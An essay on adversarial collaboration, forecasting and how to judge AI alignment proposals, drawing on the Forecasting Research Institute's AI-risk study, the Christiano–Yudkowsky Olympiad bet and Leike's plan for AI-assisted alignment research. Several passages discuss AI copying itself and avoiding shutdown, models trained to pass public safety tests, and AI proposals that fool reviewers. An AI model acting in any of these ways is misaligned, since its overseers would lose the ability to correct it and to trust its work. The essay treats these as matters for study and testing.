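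The Cogitate consortium's test of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025, had a less satisfactory outcome. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it to other regions. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect each other, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Leading supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and laboratories that were committed to neither theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

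Each theory failed an important test. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, which the researchers mostly did not find. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they did not. Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of each emphasised its successful predictions and offered explanations for the failed ones. The wider argument became angrier after the consortium announced its first results in 2023, because more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

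*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another collaboration on consciousness, describes a weakness of the format that may help explain this. Every theory has to make a prediction about every experiment. If a theory does not directly address an experiment, its supporters have to add assumptions to make a prediction, and they then have little confidence in it. If the prediction fails, they can drop the added assumptions and keep the theory. The search for a test that covers every theory can also lead to an experiment on a side issue.

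In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) first had to agree on what to measure. The team included psychologists who had published support for each of three views: that conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, that the two sides are alike, and that people at both extremes are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected any that even one of them thought was flawed. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They also tested 26 pairs of political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that favoured neither side. In one pair, the first statement was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second that state economies do better under Republican governors. A moderator who had no part in the design analysed all the data.

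In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. Extreme views also predicted rigidity, but weakly and less consistently. All the authors signed the conclusion that broad claims about a strong link between ideology and belief updating are probably unwarranted. However, they had deliberately not agreed beforehand on how large an effect would matter, so people can still dispute whether the direction of the difference is more important than its small size.

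*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a collaboration in which language models did some of the preparation. People tend to overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the error grows when that group is also a minority where the viewer lives. The models extracted each side's claims, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments, which the researchers then refined. Two experiments showed that it does, and the two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the convergence may owe more to the clear data than to the models. But models that can draft a fair list of disagreements could make such collaborations much easier to start.

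Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most had found the work harder than usual because they had to justify methods they would normally have chosen alone. Serious conflicts were rare, and most thought the effort had improved the research. About 34% reported that views had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider." All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these figures probably make the format look more successful than it is.

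### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

The closest test of this format on AI took place in April and May 2023. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months without changing each other's views much. Some readers suspected that the two groups had not understood each other's arguments, so the institute gave a smaller group more time and help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the 2023 test, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

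The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

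For eight weeks, participants argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On each call, the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which in this study were events observable by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk. Moderators joined about 35 of the calls and stepped in when forum discussions became hostile. The sceptics also read an introduction to the case for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

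The median sceptic's estimate of the risk moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's moved from 25% to 20%. Even the second change is weak evidence of persuasion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave governments' and the public's reaction to recent AI progress as the reason. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and the study had no comparison group to show how far estimates would have moved without the discussions.

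Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. When the institute asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on both sides, each group described its opponents' arguments largely as the opponents did. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for lower estimates, and the difficulty of alignment as a reason for higher ones. Most participants were also satisfied with the other group. People can summarise an argument without appreciating why someone finds it convincing, but these participants understood each other better than most people in a comment thread do.

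### How much an answer is worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

From these answers the institute calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate. If C is the event, the formula is:

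VOI = P(C) × D(estimate if C happens ‖ estimate now) + P(not C) × D(estimate if C does not happen ‖ estimate now)

D is the KL divergence, which Wentworth and Lorell also used to measure errors, but here it uses base-10 logarithms. The institute explains the measure in its data files with the forecasts of a sceptic it calls Eve. She forecast whether, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. In its report, the institute adds an invented forecaster, Alice, who forecasts whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030.

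| | Eve | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, current estimate | 3% | 20% |
| Chance of the event | 15% | 35% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the event happens | 3% | 28% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 3% | 15.7% |
| Value of information | 0 | 0.0045 |

Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* gives Eve's question a value of zero because neither answer would change her estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Alice's estimate is 20%, and it would rise to 28% if the event in her question happened. The divergence between those two estimates is 0.28 log₁₀(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 log₁₀(0.72/0.80), or 0.00797. If the event does not happen, the divergence is 0.00266. Weighting these by the 35% chance that the event happens and the 65% chance that it doesn't gives her question a value of 0.0045. Finding out for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe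 would have a value of 0.217, so her question is worth about 2% of that.

This value was typical of the better questions. A question about a dramatic event can have a very low value if the event is unlikely. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but the median sceptic gave this only a 1% chance of happening by the end of 2030. Someone with those views should expect a 99% chance that the answer will lower their estimate from 0.10% to about 0.09%.

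For both groups, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Shah, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried. Participants probably meant that people they trust would change their minds only for a good reason, but their answers also show that neither group relied much on the other's judgment.

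### The most promising crux

The institute used a second measure, the value of discrimination, for how much an answer should narrow the gap between two people. The best question by this measure was the one about copying, resources and shutdown. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find all three abilities in the best models by the end of 2030. Two slightly different versions of this question were the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The institute illustrates it with the pair who had the median result:

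| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | – |

The institute used a probability of about 22%, between Blake's and Yael's, and calculated on a logarithmic scale that the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 1.0.

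Even this small reduction depends on whose probability of the finding one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster's possible future estimates must average out to the current one, and Blake hardly moves either way. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9. The question is expected to bring the two closer only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. Any narrowing would come almost entirely from Yael. If evaluators found the abilities, the gap would grow, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly.

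One question was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide. Both groups put the chance at 5%. If such a solution appeared, the median concerned participant's estimate of the danger would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.10%. A convincing proposal would therefore reassure the concerned group but give the sceptics no reason to think they had been wrong about the original danger.

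Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things first.

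### What the study implies for proposals

The institute's study is weak evidence about how a joint test of an alignment proposal would go, because its participants did only the first half of an adversarial collaboration. They searched for informative questions, but most of the answers will not arrive until 2030, and the answer to the main question could take until 2100. Bowes and colleagues, by contrast, ran experiments and then read the results together. The institute's participants did not converge, which shows that weeks of careful discussion may not change people's minds, but it does not show how they would have reacted to a result.

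Overall risk is also harder to assess than a single method, because participants had to combine their views on technology, politics, war and human resilience. The answer to any one question could therefore change their estimates only a little. A proponent and a critic of debate could disagree about all of these topics and still agree on whether a judge accepts false arguments.

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is wider than it would be among people interested in AI generally. This is only a limited problem for the format, since a collaboration between people who already agree would be pointless. But people chosen for extreme answers often give less extreme ones when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them. The concerned group's small drop may therefore not be due to the discussions, which strengthens the conclusion that they had little effect.

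A more serious problem is that participants may not know what would change their minds. One question concerned two AI disasters, the second deadlier or more expensive than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected such disasters to raise their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's original estimate. Some concerned participants also lowered their estimates during the study because of new interest in AI policy, although the group had not expected policy changes to matter much. An author and a critic may be just as wrong when they say beforehand what a result would mean to them, which is one reason the protocol has a second round.

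Although the participants did not converge, Rosenberg and colleagues ruled out several popular explanations of the disagreement. They also found that some widely discussed events, such as faster economic growth in the 2020s, would hardly change either group's views. An author and a critic could use the same procedure to avoid spending months on an experiment that neither would find informative.

### Setting up a joint test of a proposal

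The institute's study was about risk as a whole, as was the proposal in the Effective Altruism Forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. Some work on individual proposals has come close to adversarial collaboration. Gillen and Harwood helped Wentworth and Lorell look for a replacement for the resampling theorem, and the critics who corrected the theorem about prover-estimator debate became co-authors of the paper. But in both cases the critics joined after the authors had stated their claims, and a calculation could show who was right. The format would be more useful where the result is open to interpretation and the critic expects the method to fail.

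An author and a critic of prover-estimator debate could use it on the premise that a model can learn good probabilities for claims it cannot check. They could hide two large primes in a product, as described earlier, and see whether judges accept false arguments about it. Or they could repeat the experiment in which a critic model helped to train another model on competition mathematics. Suppose the author gives the method a 70% chance of working on much more capable systems, and the critic gives it 20%. Before choosing a test, each of them writes down these estimates:

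| | Hidden primes | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, according to the author | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of success, according to the critic | 40% | 90% |
| Estimates after a success (author, critic) | 78%, 35% | 72%, 21% |
| Estimates after a failure (author, critic) | 38%, 10% | 52%, 11% |
| Expected gap after the test | 37 points | 50 points |

The expected gaps are calculated using the institute's way of combining two probabilities. Both people predict the same result on competition mathematics, so they should not expect that test to bring them closer together. It may still be worth running, because a failure would surprise them both and lower both estimates. They disagree about the hidden primes, and that test reduces the expected gap from 50 points to 37, which still leaves them far apart on the proposal as a whole. A single test is more likely to settle whether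 the premise holds for the models they used, and their joint paper should claim no more than that.

The author and the critic also have to agree on what counts as success. Bowes and colleagues show that without this agreement, the two can judge the same result differently. If judges accept 15% of the false arguments, an author who hoped for less than 20% will be pleased, but a critic who thinks anything above 1% is dangerous will not. If they can't agree on a threshold, each can state their own beforehand, so that readers at least know the dispute is about how much error is tolerable.

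To avoid testing a side issue, the critic can ask which part of the proposal the author would give up if it failed the test. If the author would only blame the size of the model, the two should choose a larger model or a different premise to test. The author can ask which part of the criticism the critic would give up if the proposal passed. A critic who would dismiss any success because the models were too weak has no reason to take part.

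The arbiter needs enough technical skill to run the experiment and should have no stake in the method. In the test with hidden primes, the arbiter should also choose the numbers and keep the factors secret, so that neither side can adjust its prompts or training to those numbers. Somebody has to pay for the computing and the arbiter's time, which will probably limit the format to proposals that developers are seriously considering.

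Some critics could not take part even with unlimited funding. Soares, for example, fears a sudden jump in ability and expects little warning before it. Unless he can name a result from present models that would change his mind about a proposal, he and its author have nothing to test together. They could still test a smaller question, such as whether a safety method keeps working when a model learns a new skill quickly, if both agreed beforehand that the answer would be evidence about the larger jump.

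## Writing down predictions before the evidence arrives

An author and a critic who cannot agree on a joint test can still each write down what they expect to happen. If they don't, each can look at the result and decide that their own view had led them to expect it. They may do this honestly, because people who hold a general view about how AI will develop have to work out what it implies about a particular event, and that is much easier once they know how the event turned out.

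### Registered reports

Psychologists have a related problem because journals normally decide whether to publish a study after seeing the results, which gives researchers a reason to report the analyses that worked and omit the others. For a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so researchers can still publish if their hypothesis fails.

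Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. If 44% were the true rate for all studies and every positive result were published, about 29 of every 30 negative results would have to disappear for journals to reach 96%. Some researchers presumably never submitted their negative results, and others may have tried different analyses until one came out positive.

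Registration may not explain the whole gap. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, such as old findings they suspect are wrong, and those would fail more often anyway. O'Mahony (2023) wrote in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias as intended.

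A registered report also commits only the people who run the study, so a critic who made no forecast can still say the result was no surprise.

### An argument without a record

Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued for years about how suddenly AI will transform the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects the world's economic output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which would give people some warning. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, perhaps with little visible effect on the economy beforehand.

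In November 2021, a new program called EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from far less practice than earlier programs. In a published discussion with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that this result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). Christiano disagreed, saying he expected steady progress where many people were competing over something valuable, and few people had tried to make programs learn these games so quickly. By one estimate, the earlier program would have needed about four times as much practice. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, so another fourfold improvement did not shock him.

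Yudkowsky complained that Christiano rarely said which concrete events his view allowed. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept pointing to isolated events with a 10% chance on Christiano's view, which were weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view unless it had given them a higher chance. Both had a point. Neither had written down a probability for such an improvement beforehand, so readers could not tell whose view the result favoured. Christiano offered to make predictions about future results instead.

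### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on. Both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to last only until AI suddenly killed everyone. As the Astral Codex Ten essay puts it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead." They eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils with six problems over two days.

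Christiano recorded the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. They bet for credit rather than money on whether an AI built before the exam could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

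Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a system had solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that a prediction market had settled the narrow question as "yes", with Christiano confirming the result.

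### What the medal was worth

Someone who thought the two views equally likely in 2022 can calculate how much the medal should change their mind. They multiply the odds they started with by the ratio of the two forecasts:

odds after = odds before × (0.16 / 0.08) = 1 × 2 = 2

Odds of two to one are a probability of 2/3, so Yudkowsky's view goes from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, or 0.91, and Yudkowsky's view would have fallen only to 48%. An event that both people think unlikely tells an observer very little when it fails to happen. The result also depends on the exact numbers and terms:

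| Result | Yudkowsky's forecast | Christiano's forecast | Yudkowsky's view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 67% |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 48% |
| Gold, if Yudkowsky had said 32% | 32% | 8% | 80% |
| Gold, with a looser deadline | 16% | 10% | 62% |

Christiano had urged Yudkowsky to publish a higher number if he believed it, since a cautious forecast would earn less credit. The last row reflects a misunderstanding about the date. Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the exam. Christiano later said he would have gone up to about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

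One commenter thought doubling the odds was far too much and suggested multiplying them by about 1.05. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice to observers. Each of them had thought about the question for only a few hours, so the medal tested their quick guesses more than their theories. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their forecasts differed because of their theories, and that otherwise gold had a 12% chance under either theory. Gold then has a probability of 12.4% under Yudkowsky's theory and 11.6% under Christiano's. A gold medal therefore multiplies the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's theory by 1.07, which raises a 50% probability to 52%.

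Another commenter had a hunch that gold would be easier than most people thought, gave it a 30% chance, and outscored Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky outscored Christiano.

### What it said about the larger dispute

Christiano had warned that the bet would be weak evidence on whether progress is gradual in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Shortly before the 2025 exam, he wrote that AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. In 2022, Yudkowsky had stressed that he first proposed betting on several events that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to find terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the end of the world.

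Outside commentators did not think the medal settled the dispute. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz called the result not very clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. The Astral Codex Ten essay, written before the outcome, had advised readers to shift their views slightly towards Yudkowsky's if an AI won. One forum reader who reviewed the 2021 discussion thought Yudkowsky had won on the Olympiad but Christiano was slightly ahead overall, because Christiano had predicted more investment and revenue before AI reached human level. Another reader admitted losing track of which beliefs had caused the disagreement.

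I think the sceptics about the bet are right. Years of argument had not produced an answer that both sides could accept, and the bet did, but neither side cared much about the question it answered. More bets would help, though slowly. Even if every forecast favours the same person by two to one, it takes seven independent events in a row to turn even odds into more than 99%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

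The Forecasting Research Institute collected a much larger set of forecasts in 2022, before its study of sceptics and concerned participants. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters for four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The discussions barely changed either group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run.

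The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI. This table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
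| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists, but this overstates the evidence because the four results are not independent. They all came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong on all four.

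Forecasters expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. The superforecasters expected less change than the specialists on both these questions and the AI ones, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

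Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. A person who correctly predicts that next year's models will do better on a safety test may therefore have shown only that they can extrapolate a trend.

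The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks have all been close to zero. An optimist and a pessimist about AI could have equally good records. A set of 38 questions, few of them about AI, was always unlikely to show whose forecasts to trust. This may change when the next questions resolve in 2030, which is also the deadline for the cruxes from the institute's later adversarial collaboration.

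### Writing a prediction about a proposal

A forecast about an alignment proposal needs a named method, a measurable failure, a date, a judge, and a probability from each side. "This training won't work on stronger models" has none of these, so the forecaster could claim success if any stronger model ever misbehaved.

Thornley's proposal for AI agents that do not resist shutdown is a good candidate for a better one. The training reduced interference with shutdown in two language models of about 8 billion parameters, but a critic may doubt that it would work as well on a larger one. The two sides could record this, with probabilities that I have invented:

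| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Method | The published training, applied to a freely downloadable language model with at least 70 billion parameters |
| Measure | The average probability that the model pays to influence shutdown, on new prompts of the same kind |
| Failure | The training lowers this probability by less than a third |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | A researcher whom both sides name now and who has no stake in the method |
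| Probability of failure | 20% according to the author, 60% according to the critic |

The original training lowered the average probability by 52% in one model and 45% in the other, so a reduction of less than a third would be clearly worse. The two sides should also agree that the forecast is void if nobody runs the experiment by the date, or if the larger model hardly ever interferes with shutdown even without the training, because then there is little for the training to reduce.

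If the training fails, the odds shift by a factor of three towards the critic, so an undecided reader should go from 50% to 75% confidence in the critic's view of how the method scales. If it succeeds, the odds shift by a factor of two towards the author, and the same reader should go to 67% confidence in the author's view. Readers learn something either way, whereas the Olympiad bet would have told them almost nothing if no AI had won.

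As in a joint test, each side should also record how the result would change their view of how well the method would work on much more capable systems. Nobody can force them to change their view as they said they would, but readers can ask why if they don't.

A single pass mark also discards information, because training that lowered the probability by 32% would count the same as training that did nothing. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives each predicted achievement a low and a high threshold. One low threshold was for an AI to solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, a feat Christiano had given a 4% chance for 2022 to 2025. The author asked two AI models whether the thresholds had been met.

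The models rated one low threshold, for games that an AI makes from a short prompt, as probably met, citing games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that people had done more of the work on those games than the threshold allowed. AI models can check many forecasts with little effort, but the two sides still need a person who can overrule the models.

### How predictions go wrong

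Vague terms cause disputes even when the event seems clear. An Olympiad medal has official rules and a published pass mark, yet traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether an AI could qualify by solving the previous year's problems. Christiano ruled on the market's page that only the 2025 exam would count. Before that exam, he also posted a long list of conditions. A system had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and would get no partial credit. Its developers had to choose the software and settings beforehand, so they could not run a hundred systems and report whichever won.

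The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out after the exam that a team of pupils that would struggle to win bronze might reliably win gold if its leader gave them several days per problem, let them work together, or submitted only their best answers. The leader could also withdraw the team without telling anyone if it did badly. A company that gets a poor result from a safety method can likewise keep it quiet, so a forecast about a method should cover only experiments that somebody announces before running them.

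Other forecasts have clear terms but, like the competition mathematics test described earlier, concern events that both sides expect. To find events they disagree about, an author and a critic can each write down probabilities for the same twenty events without seeing the other's, then register the ones where their numbers differ most. Each should choose half of the final list. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the Olympiad because they disagreed about it most, and people's most extreme forecasts are often their least careful.

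A measure can also stop being useful for the question it was meant to answer. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) distinguished results that would cause excitement from results that would reveal something new. The medal that AI systems earned was mostly just exciting, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). On a difficulty scale by the coach of the US team, the five problems the systems solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 on a similar exam and one rated 40 at the previous Olympiad. The new systems were impressively reliable, but the exam had no problem of the right difficulty to show whether they could do anything new.

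Developers can also train models on the safety tests. If the shutdown prompts were public, a model might learn to avoid interfering with shutdown only on those prompts, so the judge should keep them secret, as with the hidden primes.

Claims about systems that do not yet exist are the hardest to register. An author and a critic can make a forecast conditional and score it once the condition is met. They might register, for example, the forecast that if a model can do a month of a programmer's work unaided, the shutdown training will still pass the same test on it. Conditional forecasts don't help with a danger that appears only in systems powerful enough to do irreversible harm. Christiano's forecast about the world economy has clear terms and a public record, but the systems in dispute may already be in use by the time anyone can score it.

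## Judging whether a proposal has survived criticism

Developers choosing a safety method and funders choosing what to support often consider proposals that nobody has refuted. The lack of a refutation counts in a proposal's favour only if someone would probably have found a fatal flaw by now, had there been one. That likelihood depends on how many qualified people looked for a flaw, how likely each was to find it, and whether they would all have missed the same things.

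Suppose each reader has a 20% chance of finding a given fatal flaw. If five readers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. But readers with similar training tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose half of all fatal flaws are invisible to everyone in the field, and each reader has a 40% chance of finding any one of the others. Each reader still has a 20% chance on average, but the chance that all five miss the flaw rises to 54%, and adding more readers with the same training cannot bring it below 50%.

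The table shows how much the readers' silence should lower the estimate of someone who initially gave the proposal an 80% chance of having a fatal flaw. It assumes that critics never mistake a sound proposal for a flawed one, and that an outsider has a 20% chance of finding either kind of flaw.

| Readers who found nothing | Chance that they would all miss a flaw | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
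| 5 independent readers | 33% | 57% |
| 5 with the same blind spots | 54% | 68% |
| 4 with the same blind spots and 1 outsider | 45% | 64% |
| 20 independent readers | 1% | 4% |
| 20 with the same blind spots | 50% | 67% |

Replacing one of the five insiders with an outsider does more good than adding fifteen insiders. The 20% is a guess, but probably not a harsh one, since reviewers in the medical experiments found only about three in ten of the major errors researchers had planted. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the decision. With a 57% chance of a flaw, a funder could still reasonably pay for a small experiment, which might reveal the flaw, but a developer should not rely on the method to control a powerful system.

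### Who read it and what they checked

Votes and comment counts are poor evidence that anyone looked for a flaw. A calculation, an objection to a particular step, or a restatement of the proposal that the author accepted as fair is better evidence. Harms's formula for corrigibility had readers for more than a year, but few of them had worked through the mathematics.

It also helps to list the proposal's premises and note who has examined each one. For prover-estimator debate, the list might begin like this:

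| Premise | Who examined it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem follows from its assumptions | Chen, Li and Xun | They found an error in the definition of stability and fixed it |
| Models can learn good probabilities for claims they cannot check | Guan and Hou | Small models learned almost nothing, but were probably too weak for a fair test |
| The arguments people care about are stable | The method's authors and other theorists | Some kinds of argument are stable and others are not, but it is unclear how common each kind is in practice |

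Readers can be fairly confident in the theorem, because outsiders checked it closely enough to find a mistake. But anyone who plans to train a system this way is also relying on the other two premises, which have had much weaker tests.

For each serious objection, the reader should read to the end of the exchange to see whether the critic accepted the author's answer. If the critic just stopped replying, the objection may still be unanswered, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the critic. The reader should also check which version the critics read, because later changes to the method may have removed the old flaw or added a new one.

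When two people review a proposal separately, the overlap between the faults they find gives a rough idea of how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one reviewer finds six real faults, another finds five, and two faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found two of the first reviewer's six, or a third. If the second reviewer's five are also a third of all the faults, there are about 15, and the two reviewers have found nine of them. This estimate is too low if the reviewers think alike, because they then find and miss the same faults.

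### Whether judging is easier than writing

These checks are useful only if people can recognise a good proposal once they study it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, based a research plan on the idea that they can. People would build an AI system just aligned enough to do alignment research and use it to align stronger systems, rather than solve alignment completely themselves. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an idea was promising than to come up with one, so a model could suggest a million ideas and people could pick the best. He added that if people can't judge proposals even with AI assistance, they will also struggle to adopt the good ones that humans write.

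OpenAI adopted a version of the plan the following year. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed to build a trustworthy AI that does alignment research and to work out how to align superintelligent systems within four years.

Forum users had already attacked the plan in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). One argued that developers who select AI proposals for looking good to a reviewer also select proposals that fool the reviewer. Another illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system that picked among them at random would find a working proposal about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Choosing the most promising-looking documents would not help, because the bad ones look promising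 too.

Christiano replied that the same argument would count against human authors, since most of the documents a person could write to impress a reviewer would also be wrong. The argument also applies about equally to careless and expert reviewers, so he thought it left out what mattered most. In his view, fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But when it is long, and equally well-informed critics can point out flaws, "it rapidly becomes easier to just do good work", though this depends on the kind of work.

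The objector answered that people know how they arrived at their ideas and can show others their reasoning, which is harder for them to fake than a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that it could more easily produce a fake explanation in human terms than a real one. The commenter with the invented numbers agreed that long study removes many bad proposals, but guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ persuasive documents would remain after Christiano had thought for five years.

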